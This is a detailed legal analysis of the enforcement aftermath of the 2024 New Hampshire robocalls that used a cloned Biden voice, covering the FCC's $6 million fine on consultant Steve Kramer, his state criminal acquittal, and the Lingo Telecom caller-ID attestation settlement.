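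The FCC took comments until 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. Swenson had reported that a decision could come as early as late October, but on 30 October EPIC was still urging the agency to deny the petition. The agency appears not to have ruled by early December, so campaigns still need consent before they call a mobile phone with an AI voice.

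## The $6 million federal fine on the consultant

In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million over the New Hampshire calls, the largest financial penalty anyone involved has faced. Kramer has refused to pay. The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) has since made clear that he doesn't have to pay unless the Justice Department sues him and wins.

The FCC proposed the fine in a notice it adopted on 23 May 2024. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice but never answered the allegations, and the commissioners voted on 26 September to impose the full amount. The FCC therefore reached its conclusions without hearing a defence, though much of its evidence comes from Kramer's own emails and his interview with investigators.

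### A false number, knowingly sent

Under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the FCC had to show that the caller ID number was false, that Kramer was responsible for it, and that he meant to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

The caller ID showed Kathy Sullivan's number, which was inaccurate because she had nothing to do with the calls. Her phone was on an account in her spouse's name, and at least one recipient saw that name on the screen. The FCC also considered the number misleading because its New Hampshire area code suggested a local caller.

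Kramer could be fined even though he did not dial the calls himself, because the FCC's rule under the Act covers people who cause a false caller ID "directly, or indirectly". He had given Voice Broadcasting detailed instructions, and he told investigators that supplying Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move by me".

The Act forbids causing a caller ID service to "knowingly transmit" false information. Read literally, "knowingly" applies to the service, which usually doesn't know whether a number is genuine. The FCC's rule applies it instead to the person behind the call. Congress almost certainly intended that, since the literal reading would excuse nearly every spoofer, but Kramer could raise the point if the case reached a court.

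### Intent to defraud and intent to harm

Fraud ordinarily has five elements: a false statement, the materiality of the fact misstated, knowledge that the statement is false, intent to deceive, and the victim's reliance on it. The FCC does not require reliance, because the Act punishes the intent to defraud whether or not the fraud works. It had taken the same view in spoofing cases in 2021 and 2023. Reliance would have been hard to prove in New Hampshire, where all three voters who sued had voted anyway.

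The FCC identified three false statements: that Biden had recorded the message, that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November, and that calling Sullivan would remove them from the calling list. The claim about November is the most debatable because the script only implied it. The other two are clearer, since Kramer knew that Biden had not recorded the message and that Sullivan had no control over the list.

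Loyaan Egal, then head of the FCC's enforcement bureau, told the September meeting that Kramer had tried to deceive voters about every part of the call, including the voice and the number it came from, according to CyberScoop's *FCC hits operative behind New Hampshire robocall with $6 million fine*.

The FCC also concluded that Kramer meant to harm voters by talking them out of voting, and to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of calls from confused strangers. The agency has long treated unwanted return calls as a harm to the real owner of a spoofed number. Kramer told investigators that automated calls always bring a response, and that when he uses a campaign's number he asks for a line that won't get tied up, but he took no such care with Sullivan's number. She spent the rest of that evening and all of the next day trying to correct the misinformation.

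Any one of the purposes in the Act is enough, so the harm to Sullivan could support the fine even if a jury believed that Kramer only wanted to warn the country about AI. His best reply would be that he expected people to call her but didn't want them to. The FCC inferred intent from that expectation, and a jury might not. But Kramer approved a recording that told thousands of people to call her, which makes it hard to present the calls she received as a side effect.

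### What the cloned voice added

Kramer's offence was using a false number. The FCC acknowledged that a violation of the Act does not depend on what the call says. If Kramer had sent the same recording from his own number, he would not have violated the Act, though he would still have needed consent to call mobiles and would still have faced state charges. The spoofed calls could still have violated the Act if he had hired a human impressionist or read the script in his own voice.

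The FCC used the cloned voice mainly as evidence of intent, since someone who commissions a copy of the president's voice plainly wants listeners to believe the president is speaking. The FCC also thought the voice and the number strengthened each other. A message in Kramer's voice from Kramer's phone would have persuaded nobody, and Biden's voice was more convincing from the number of someone running the Biden write-in campaign. The agency cited the misuse of AI again as a reason for a heavier fine.

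The Act therefore works well against callers who hide their identity but poorly against voice cloning itself. A caller who uses a truthful number is easy to find, which will deter most people planning a fraud, but perhaps not someone who wants publicity. A caller could also rent a New Hampshire number. The FCC counted Kramer's local area code as misleading in itself, but it would have a harder case against a caller who really held the number displayed.

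### How the FCC reached $6 million

The FCC started from $1,000 per call, its usual figure for mass spoofing. It doubled that because Kramer had acted intentionally, caused substantial harm and committed what it called egregious misconduct. It then applied the $2,000 to 3,000 of the 9,581 calls Voice Broadcasting had placed, because staff had checked a sample of that size and confirmed that each call carried Sullivan's number.

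The legal maximum was $14,067 per call, about seven times what the FCC charged.

| Basis | Calls | Amount per call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base amount, verified calls | 3,000 | $1,000 | $3 million |
| Fine imposed | 3,000 | $2,000 | $6 million |
| The same rate for every call | 9,581 | $2,000 | $19.2 million |
| Legal maximum, verified calls | 3,000 | $14,067 | $42.2 million |
| Legal maximum for every call | 9,581 | $14,067 | $134.8 million |

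The FCC counted only some of the calls because checking each one can take a long time, and because it thought that in a large scheme a fine on a sample is enough to punish the offender and prevent a repeat. In earlier cases, it had justified the $1,000 base by saying that a higher amount was unlikely to work better. That is true for someone who is judgment-proof, but it is also true of sums much smaller than $6 million. The law required the FCC to consider Kramer's ability to pay, but the order contains no estimate of his means, and Kramer had never asked for a reduction.

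Congress made spoofing easier to punish than most violations of communications law. The FCC usually has to send people without an FCC licence a warning, called a citation, and can fine them only if they offend again. But it can fine a spoofer for a first offence, without having to show that the violation was wilful or repeated. Kramer's calls all went out within about an hour on one evening, so under the usual procedure he might have received only a warning.

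### Simington's dissent

Nathan Simington, a Republican commissioner, cast the only dissent and did not explain it. He had already given his reason in a statement released on 5 September 2024 in another case, over a fine on television stations that had shown a Hot Wheels commercial during a Hot Wheels children's programme. He wrote that he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture" until the FCC had determined the limits of its powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024).

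His concern was *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a Supreme Court decision from June of that year. It held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through in-house proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil suits over money. The FCC also fines people without a jury. When Radio World asked about two other unexplained dissents, on pirate radio and an amateur radio operator, a spokesperson pointed to the same statement (*Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC's Forfeitures*).

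Simington probably did not dispute the facts about Kramer. Four months earlier, in the case against the carrier Lingo, he had written that the caller ID on the same calls was "undeniably spoofed" (*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, 2024). Brendan Carr, the other Republican, did not dissent from Kramer's fine. But he shared some of Simington's doubts about *Jarkesy* and had warned that the agency was on "thinning ice", according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024).

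### Why Kramer does not have to pay yet

The FCC gave Kramer 30 days to pay from the order's release on 30 September 2024. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned people who flood phones with such calls that "we will find you and you will pay". In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* reported that Kramer was refusing to pay the fine and the $22,500 that a federal court had awarded to three voters. Six months later, the Supreme Court confirmed that the law allowed him to refuse to pay the fine.

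*FCC v. AT&T* concerned phone customers' location data, not robocalls. AT&T and Verizon had sold access to that data, and in 2018 the press reported that a Missouri sheriff had used a service offering it by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued in the appeals courts that *Jarkesy* made the fines unconstitutional. One court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected the same argument from Verizon.

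On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, holding that an FCC forfeiture order does not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC cannot seize property or place a lien on it, charge interest on the unpaid sum, penalise the recipient for ignoring the order, or hold the order against the recipient in its other proceedings. The carriers had pointed out that the statute uses the words "shall be liable", and Kramer's order uses substantially the same words. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this language only authorises a lawsuit.

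If the recipient doesn't pay, the FCC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which can choose to sue within five years of the date of the order. The defendant can demand a jury, and the government must prove its case again without relying on the FCC's factual findings. The FCC's view of the law doesn't bind the court either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy*, some lower courts had previously required defendants to accept the agency's legal conclusions.

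Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with this reading of the Seventh Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), he would have given the carriers their money back because they had paid in the good-faith belief that they had no choice.

The FCC fined the carriers under its general penalty provision and Kramer under the spoofing statute. But it used the same kind of notice against Kramer and named the same collection procedure in his order, so the Court's reasoning should apply to him too. The answer to Simington's question is that the agency may keep issuing fines without a jury because the fines have no force on their own.

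A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) predicted that carriers "will simply decline to pay and wait to be sued", and that the FCC would lack the resources to bring all the cases. The Congressional Research Service also expects more refusals, but notes that trials are expensive and companies worry about their reputations. Many also need the FCC's approval for other things. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) observes that companies that regularly appear before the agency may gain more from settling on good terms than from the chance of winning in court. Lingo, which depends on access to the phone network, settled for $1 million. Kramer holds no FCC licence and needs nothing from the agency, so the ruling weakens the FCC most against people like him.

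### How much the government collects

Even before the ruling, the government collected very little of the penalties the FCC imposed on robocallers. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in penalties for robocalls and related telemarketing violations since 2015, and that the government had collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000.

The figure is old, but the problem seems to have persisted, since the Justice Department had pursued only two of the nine robocall cases referred to it by late 2023. Communications Daily reported in 2024 that, according to lawyers in the field, the department does not pursue most FCC fines overall.

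The FCC issued its order against Kramer about eight months after the calls, but the process then stopped at the Justice Department. Tracing a caller quickly therefore adds little to the threat of a fine unless the Justice Department is also likely to sue.

### Scott Rhodes

The department can win such a case when it chooses to bring one. In 2018 Scott Rhodes, who lived in Idaho and Montana, sent thousands of racist and antisemitic recordings to people in several states. He used false local numbers so that people would answer. He targeted Brooklyn, Iowa, after a local woman was murdered. He also made more than 2,000 calls to Charlottesville, Virginia, during the prosecution of the man who had driven into a crowd there and killed a woman.

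The FCC fined Rhodes $9,918,000 in January 2021. The Department of Justice put the number of spoofed calls at 4,959, or $2,000 per call, the same rate as Kramer's later fine. The department sued eight months after the fine and in October 2023 asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. The court reviewed the evidence afresh and in 2024 ordered Rhodes to pay the full amount, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*.

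| | Scott Rhodes | Steve Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2018 | 21 January 2024 |
| FCC order | January 2021 | 30 September 2024 |
| Calls penalised | 4,959 | 3,000 of 9,581 |
| Fine | $9,918,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Justice Department suit | September 2021 | None apparent by early December 2026 |
| Court judgment | 2024, for the full amount | None |

The judgment came about six years after the calls. It allowed the government to pursue Rhodes's assets, which the FCC's order alone did not. The department's announcement doesn't mention any payment, so it leaves open whether he has paid any of the $9.9 million.

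The court also issued an injunction forbidding him to break the spoofing and robocall laws again. When a defendant has little money, an injunction may matter more than a fine, because a judge can jail someone who violates an injunction. The FCC cannot issue injunctions, but the government can seek one from the court when it sues to collect a fine.

### Whether the Justice Department will sue Kramer

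The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Kramer in the 26 months since the FCC's order. Its five-year deadline is 30 September 2029 if counted from the order's release, but a cautious lawyer would file by 26 September, counting from the commissioners' vote.

The case looks strong on the evidence. Kramer has admitted choosing the number, writing the script and ordering the calls, and the government could submit his recorded interview to the court. Because so little is in dispute, it might win without a trial, as it seems to have done against Rhodes. Kramer also failed to appear in the voters' lawsuit. If he ignored a federal collection suit too, the government could ask for a default judgment.

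A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The acquittal doesn't prevent a federal civil case, which concerns a different offence and requires less proof, but it shows that a jury can hear about these calls and side with him.

The department may still decide that the case isn't worth bringing. A Morgan Lewis article co-written by Egal, who led the FCC's enforcement bureau when it fined Kramer, lists limited resources, other priorities, weak evidence and unrelated policy considerations as reasons to decline. The decision can involve both the department's Civil Division and the local US attorney's office, and the department can settle for less than the full sum. It had issued no formal policy on such cases when FBT Gibbons published *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*. Doubts about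 how much Kramer could pay would give the department another reason not to pursue him.

Morgan Lewis suggests that in future cases the FCC could consult the Justice Department before proposing a fine, so that government lawyers can identify gaps in the evidence or an amount that a court would not accept. This might produce fewer and smaller fines, but the government would be prepared to defend a larger share of them at trial.

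When the FCC proposed the penalty in May 2024, Sullivan said she hoped Kramer was learning that "there is a steep price for trying to rig an election" (Fortune, 2024). The department's deadline to make him pay is more than a year after New Hampshire's next presidential primary.

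## The criminal trial of the consultant

On 13 June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steve Kramer of all 22 charges over the calls. He had faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. Kramer had admitted commissioning the recording and arranging the calls, so the trial was mostly about what he had intended and whether two old statutes covered what he did.

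### The charges

Attorney General John Formella announced the indictments on 23 May 2024, the same day the FCC proposed its fine. Prosecutors charged Kramer with one felony and one misdemeanour for each of 13 residents who had received the call. Five of them lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

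Kramer had a single trial, in Belknap County. The docket in Belknap Superior Court's *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024) lists the Rockingham and Grafton cases as consolidated with Belknap's but the Merrimack cases only as related, which is probably why he stood trial on 11 counts of each offence instead of 13.

At Kramer's arraignment in June 2024, prosecutor Brendan O'Donnell persuaded the court to require $10,000 in cash bail because Kramer travelled often and had homes in several states. Ramer (2024), in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls creator makes first court appearance*, gave the sentence for voter suppression as 3½ to 7 years. New Hampshire judges set both a minimum and a maximum term, so this range is the heaviest sentence available for one count, and the 3½ years is not a mandatory minimum. The maximum sentences would have totalled 88 years if served consecutively, but a judge would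 have been very unlikely to impose them that way for one recording sent out on one evening.

### Two statutes older than voice cloning

The felony charges relied on the New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, a law last amended in 2008. It prohibits "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" based on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". Because the law covers attempts, prosecutors did not have to find a voter who had stayed home. They alleged that Kramer had disguised the source of the call, deceptively used an artificial version of a candidate's voice, or given voters misleading information.

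The misdemeanour charges relied on a 2003 law, the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*. It applies to anyone who "places a telephone call" during which that person "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". This describes someone who rings a voter and pretends to be the candidate, but Voice Broadcasting placed these calls, and the voice came from an audio file, not from Kramer speaking.

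Prosecutors tried to close this gap by charging Kramer for his own conduct or that of another person for whom he was legally accountable. This is a standard way to prosecute someone who gets an unwitting helper to carry out a crime. But the approach fits the 2003 law awkwardly, because the law is written as if the person who places the call also poses as the candidate, and nobody at Voice Broadcasting posed as Biden except by playing Kramer's recording.

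### Whether the primary was a real election

Kramer's main defence was that the Democratic primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter-suppression law did not apply. Much of the support for this argument came from the national party. In a letter of 5 January 2024, leaders of the Democratic National Committee's rules committee told the state party to educate the public that the primary was "a non-binding presidential preference event and is meaningless", as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire attorney general suggests national Dems broke law*. The state risked losing its delegates to the national convention for voting ahead of South Carolina. The national party dropped this threat only after the calls went out.

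State law gives the defence some support. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Provisions* define a presidential primary as an election "to choose delegates to a national party convention", so one can argue that voters have chosen nobody if the convention will not seat the delegates. But the same chapter defines an election as a direct vote held under the election laws, which this primary was. Under *New Hampshire Statutes § 653:5 Delegates to National Party Conventions*, voters state their preference for president "and thereby choose the delegates". On that wording, they choose the delegates when they vote, even if the convention later refuses to seat them.

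David Scanlan, the secretary of state, drew the same distinction as a defence witness. He testified that the primary is designed to elect delegates and that whether the national party accepts them "is on them", according to Litterst, in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial*. Another, simpler objection to the defence is that the main prohibition in the voter-suppression law covers deterring a person from "voting" and does not mention an election. People who went to the polls on 23 January and cast official ballots were voting in any ordinary sense.

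The state had taken this position before Kramer sent his calls. On 8 January Formella ordered the rules committee to stop calling the primary meaningless, citing the same voter-suppression law he later used against Kramer. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Unlawful Voter Suppression Cease-and-Desist Order* (2024) rejected the argument about delegates outright. But the order made the defence more appealing, because party leaders had received a warning for calling the primary meaningless, while Kramer faced prison. A Valley News opinion piece had argued that "meaningless" was an opinion protected by the First Amendment, and that the party seemed to have a point.

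Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to keep this dispute out of the trial, arguing that it was irrelevant and could confuse the jurors. In March 2025 she refused, ruling that the party's actions, and Kramer's understanding of them, were relevant to his motive and intent. She agreed to accept as fact that the state had held its presidential primary, as defined by law, on 23 January 2024. Ramer reports in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that the jurors would hear that conclusion but would not have to accept it. Judges in criminal cases usually leave jurors this freedom, because ordering them to accept a fact could decide part of the case for them.

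The ruling let the defence attack the Democratic Party's conduct in front of New Hampshire residents. O'Donnell opened by calling the robocalls "a brazen attack on the integrity" of the primary. Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, replied that the brazen attack had come from the national party, and that the robocall was Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on it.

The recording's line "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday" resembles the party's position, but the recording presented that opinion as Biden's. Kramer could have called the primary worthless in his own name without deceiving anyone about who was speaking. The misleading instruction to "save" a vote for November is also harder to defend as commentary.

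Reid also argued that the message never told anyone not to vote. The first half-dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted him. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call. The law requires only an attempt to deter someone from voting, not an explicit instruction.

### Whether Kramer impersonated a candidate

On the misdemeanour charges, the defence argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

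The argument that the caller gave no name is the weaker one. Under the law, a person can pass himself off as someone else by imitating a famous voice, without giving a name. The cloned voice would have served no purpose if listeners had not recognised it as the president's.

Whether Biden was a candidate is a closer question, because the law does not define "candidate for office". The contents page of the New Hampshire General Court's *Provisions for Purity of Elections*, the chapter that includes the impersonation law, lists no definitions section, and the election code's general definitions do not cover "candidate". The state's campaign-finance chapter, as published by the General Court, did define the word at the time, as a person "publicly declared as such and for whom votes are sought in an election". That definition applied only to its own chapter, but it is a reasonable guide to what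 legislators meant.

Biden arguably met even that definition. He had announced his re-election campaign in April 2023, and his supporters were asking New Hampshire voters to write in his name. The impersonation law also refers to a candidate "for office", not one on a particular ballot, and Biden was running for president even though he had not entered this primary. A juror could still have reasoned that a man who had deliberately stayed out of the contest was not a candidate in it. Criminal courts generally resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, so leaving "candidate" undefined was a risk for the state.

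### The warning about AI

On 11 June Kramer told the jury again that the calls were a warning about AI, and described them as his "one good deed this year". Asked whether he had done anything illegal, he answered, "I'm positive I did not", according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*.

The better reading is that Kramer was attempting to deter voters, even if he wanted reporters to expose the calls. He knew the recording urged people not to vote in the primary, and he had it sent to people he expected to vote. A good motive does not normally excuse a crime committed knowingly. But the voter-suppression law punishes an attempt, and in everyday speech people attempt only what they are trying to achieve. A juror who believed that Kramer wanted the calls exposed and did not care whether anyone stayed home might therefore have doubted that he was attempting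 to deter voters.

The warning defence does not obviously answer the impersonation charges, since a person can impersonate a candidate for a good reason. It also seems a little inconsistent with the straw-poll defence, because tampering with a meaningless poll would be a poor way to show the danger to elections. The two defences are compatible if Kramer picked a vote he thought did not count so that his demonstration would do no harm.

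The prosecution responded with evidence of concealment. O'Donnell told the jury that Kramer had paid the magician through his father's account, made up a client's name when emailing a company involved in the calls, and contacted the authorities only after the magician had named him and investigators had begun tracing the calls. The made-up client is the hardest of these to explain as part of a planned stunt. Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer had used, testified that he phoned her months later to explain his motive and that she did not believe him.

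### What the jury decided

Ramer wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence's arguments about the primary and Biden's candidacy. That is an inference, because a jury returns a verdict on each count and gives no reasons. The jurors had to agree on the verdict but not on the reasons for it. Some may have thought the primary was not an election, and others may have doubted Kramer's intent or been angrier with the Democratic Party than with him.

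The unanimous acquittal was worse for the state than a divided jury, which would have allowed a retrial. The jurors concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove any of the 22 charges beyond reasonable doubt, but they did not find that the calls were truthful or lawful. The verdict set no precedent, and because the state cannot appeal an acquittal, no higher court will use this case to decide whether the two statutes cover a cloned voice. A conviction would probably have led to an appeal, which might have settled that question.

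Kramer still faced civil liability. In the voters' federal lawsuit, a court later entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, according to the League of Women Voters. The impersonation law also allows the attorney general to seek a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. If each of the 9,581 calls counted as a violation, the maximum would be about $9.6 million. The state does not appear to have sought this penalty, and a claim for it would face the same uncertainty about the word "candidate".

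### How much the old wording mattered

The law's outdated wording was a serious problem for the misdemeanour charges. New Hampshire has since passed statutes aimed specifically at deepfakes, which should spare prosecutors some of the arguments over wording.

The wording is a poor explanation for the felony acquittals. The voter-suppression law covers attempts to deter people from voting by any kind of deception, whatever the technology. If Kramer had hired an impressionist, the defence could have made the same arguments about the straw poll and his good intentions. A deepfake statute would not necessarily have stopped jurors from accepting them.

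The unusual status of the primary probably mattered more. If Kramer had sent the same recording before a general election, he could not have argued that the vote was a straw poll or that Biden was not a candidate. He would have been left with only the warning and the missing name as arguments.

### The risk of prison for the next offender

When Formella announced the charges, he said he hoped the state and federal cases would "send a strong deterrent signal". The verdict weakened that signal. Investigators had identified Kramer within weeks, prosecutors had charged him within four months, and he had admitted the main facts, but he was acquitted. Someone planning a similar scheme could reasonably conclude that they are much more likely to be caught than to go to prison.

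Despite this verdict, a copycat would still face a real chance of prison. The next case may not involve a disputed primary, and a claim to be warning the public will be less believable now that the public has been warned. Prosecutors elsewhere also won convictions over a 2020 robocall scheme that used no AI. Even a defendant who is acquitted has to post bail, pay a lawyer and spend a year or more facing a possible long sentence.

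Those costs may not bother someone who wants attention. Kramer told the jury that he had no regrets and that his calls had probably spurred AI regulation in several states. The trial gave those claims national coverage.

When it charged Kramer, the New Hampshire Department of Justice said it was still investigating "other potentially responsible parties". It does not appear to have brought criminal charges against any of them.

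## The phone carrier that vouched for a false number

Lingo Telecom put at least 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls onto the public phone network and gave each one the highest available assurance that the caller ID was genuine. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $1 million and to change how it checks customers and signs their calls. The FCC accused Lingo of vouching for Kathy Sullivan's number without checking whether its customer had any right to use it, but never of knowing what the recording said.

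### How carriers sign calls

Phone networks traditionally passed along whatever number the caller's equipment supplied, which made spoofing easy. Under the TRACED Act, which Congress passed in 2019, the FCC required most carriers to adopt a digital signature system called STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021. The system works only on networks that carry calls as internet data. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows.

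1. A carrier obtains a digital certificate that identifies it to other carriers. To get one it needs a token from the system's administrator, which it presents to one of 11 approved companies.
2. When a customer places a call, the originating carrier decides how far it can vouch for the displayed number and records this as an A, B or C. It then signs that information with a secret key.
3. The signature travels with the call through any carriers in between.
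4. The receiving carrier uses a matching public key to confirm who signed the information and that nobody has altered it.
5. The receiving carrier weighs the attestation level alongside other evidence, such as calling patterns, and may connect the call, label it as suspected spam or block it.

The signature proves which carrier vouched for the number, but a careless carrier can put a valid signature on a false claim.

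An industry standard defines the three levels.

| Level | What the signing carrier claims | Fit with Life Corporation's New Hampshire calls |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | Wrong, because Life had no link to Sullivan's number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The best fit |
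| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, as when a call arrives from abroad | Arguable, if Kramer counts as the caller instead of Life |

Lingo had served Life for 16 years and knew who it was, so it could properly have given the calls a B.

The FCC said the false A-level attestation made receiving carriers less likely to block or flag the calls. That is plausible, but the agency did not show how many calls a B-level attestation would have stopped. A B-level attestation means only that the carrier hasn't verified the number, and many lawful calls carry one. A B-level attestation from Lingo also wouldn't have affected any calls that other carriers put onto the network.

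### The tick-box form

Lingo gave the FCC two explanations for the signatures. On 20 February 2024 it described a technical mistake, writing that the switch handling Life's calls had "inadvertently" signed them with an A. Five weeks later, in answer to a subpoena, it described company policy, saying it had verified the ownership of the number through its contract with Life. The FCC said it remained unclear which explanation was accurate.

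The contract was a one-page form that Lingo had drafted, dated 2 July 2021. By ticking a box, Life certified that it would identify its customers and had "a verified association with the telephone number used for the call". Based on this form, Lingo gave every call Life sent an A-level attestation, whatever number the call displayed. Two days before the date on the form, Lingo had told the FCC that it had fully implemented STIR/SHAKEN.

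The form was two and a half years old when Kramer chose Sullivan's number, so it could not have given Lingo any information about that number. As far as the FCC could tell, Lingo had no practice of reviewing such forms or testing their reliability.

The FCC had never set a standard fine for a false attestation, so it used its $1,000-per-call fine for spoofing, reasoning that a false A-level attestation makes a spoofed call more harmful. Its staff had verified 2,000 calls, which brought the proposed fine to $2 million. The legal maximum was $24,496 per call, or about $49 million in total. The agency declined to adjust the amount up or down, but it warned carriers that weak customer checks could bring higher fines in future because callers can now easily combine spoofing with AI.

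### Whether Lingo had followed the industry standard

Lingo's defence was that Life's certification was enough, and the industry standard gives this some support. The standard lists several ways for a carrier to verify a customer's link to a number, the simplest being that the carrier assigned the number itself. But a carrier can also vouch for a number from another company if it has "ascertained" that the customer may use it, for example through a business agreement. Lingo could argue that the form was such an agreement.

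The FCC answered that a carrier cannot meet its obligation with a blanket form that shifts all responsibility to the customer. It also cited guidance from the Governance Authority, the industry body that sets STIR/SHAKEN policy. The guidance lists an A-level attestation on an illegally spoofed call as improper. That goes further than the FCC needed, because the attestation would be improper even if the carrier had checked carefully and been deceived.

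All five commissioners supported issuing the notice, but the two Republicans expressed reservations in concurring statements. Brendan Carr warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", in which an agency invents an obligation while punishing someone for breaking it. He noted that the notice was not a final decision and promised to keep an open mind. Nathan Simington went further, writing that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards" and that its defence was not unreasonable, because the FCC had never required more. He asked whether every carrier now needed new contracts with its customers, what those contracts should say, and whether a carrier without them should expect to pay $1,000 per call. He accepted that an emergency might justify acting first, but he wanted the FCC to start writing proper rules at once.

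Geoffrey Starks, a Democrat, wrote that Lingo had verified a relationship that did not exist and that it should have known did not exist.

The FCC has the better argument on the wording of the standard. A carrier can't ascertain that a customer may use a number without learning something about the number, and Lingo learned nothing about this one. Simington's complaint still matters for deterrence, because a carrier can weigh the cost of a check against the risk of a penalty only if it knows which check will satisfy the regulator. Lingo settled, so no court decided who was right.

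### The settlement

On 21 August 2024 the FCC's enforcement bureau closed the case with a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that has the force of an FCC order. Under the terms in the FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo agreed to pay half of the proposed fine, with $100,000 due within 30 days and three instalments of $300,000 over the rest of the year.

The decree makes the $1 million a debt to the United States. If Lingo misses a payment, the whole balance becomes due with interest, and Lingo has given up its right to have a court hear the case from the beginning. The government is therefore in a much stronger position against Lingo than against Kramer, whom it would have to sue.

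Lingo admitted the facts for the purposes of the decree and FCC civil enforcement. The agreed account follows Lingo's second explanation, that the signatures were company policy. It adds that Lingo had relied on the form, past research into Life and its long history of calling patterns, but had done nothing else to find out whether Life's clients could use the number.

Telecompetitor (2024) carried the FCC's announcement, which called the compliance plan the first of its kind. Its main terms are these.

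| Subject | What Lingo agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Signatures | Give an A only when Lingo itself supplied the displayed number |
| Business customers buying lines that carry many calls at once | Obtain the legal name, address, phone number, type of business, any federal tax or business registration number, and recent proof of good standing, with records to support most of these; confirm that no court or agency has found the customer in breach of robocall law |
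| Other carriers sending it calls | Collect the same details; confirm that the carrier has answered traceback requests for the past year and forbids unlawful traffic in its contracts |
| Payment | Refuse cryptocurrency, gift cards and cash |
| Supervision | Appoint a senior compliance officer, train staff every year, and report any breach within 15 days |

The rule on signatures is stricter than the industry standard and would have prevented the false attestation, because Lingo had not supplied Sullivan's number. The customer checks would probably have made less difference, because Life was a real company with a long trading history and could presumably have produced most of the paperwork. Lingo would also have been checking Life, not the person planning the fraud, who was a client of Life's affiliate.

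These obligations run until August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each breach. Lingo's compliance officer must certify to the enforcement bureau, under penalty of perjury, that the company has followed the plan. Reports were due in November 2024, August 2025 and August 2026, but the decree does not require anyone to publish them, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether Lingo has complied. The FCC described the decree at some length in an April 2026 proposal for new rules and mentioned no breach, though it would be unlikely to announce one there. Lingo settled separately with the voters who had sued it.

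### The threat to cut Lingo off

The FCC had used a faster sanction six months before the settlement. On 6 February 2024, 16 days after the calls, its enforcement bureau sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter and published a notice to every other US carrier. tlp.law's *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom* (2024) explains that Lingo had 48 hours to deal effectively with its illegal traffic and 14 days to adopt measures that would keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. If it missed either deadline, other carriers could refuse all its calls, provided they told the FCC and briefly explained why.

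The notice also protected carriers from liability under communications law if they blocked Lingo's traffic. Without that protection, a carrier that blocked a competitor's traffic could face a complaint for disrupting lawful service. Blocking was voluntary at this stage, but the FCC said it might later require it, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Demands Entity Behind N.H. Robocalls Stop Illegal Effort* (2024). The letter, which Gizmodo quoted, raised the prospect of other carriers "permanently blocking" Lingo's traffic. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, later said the agency had told other carriers to go ahead and stop carrying the traffic, but the notice was conditional.

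Lingo replied the next day and again on the fourteenth day. It had already suspended Life's service, so the threat wasn't needed to stop the New Hampshire calls, but it did press Lingo to improve its checks on its other customers. The FCC took another three and a half months to propose a fine, and under the settlement Lingo's last instalment was not due until August 2025, 19 months after the calls.

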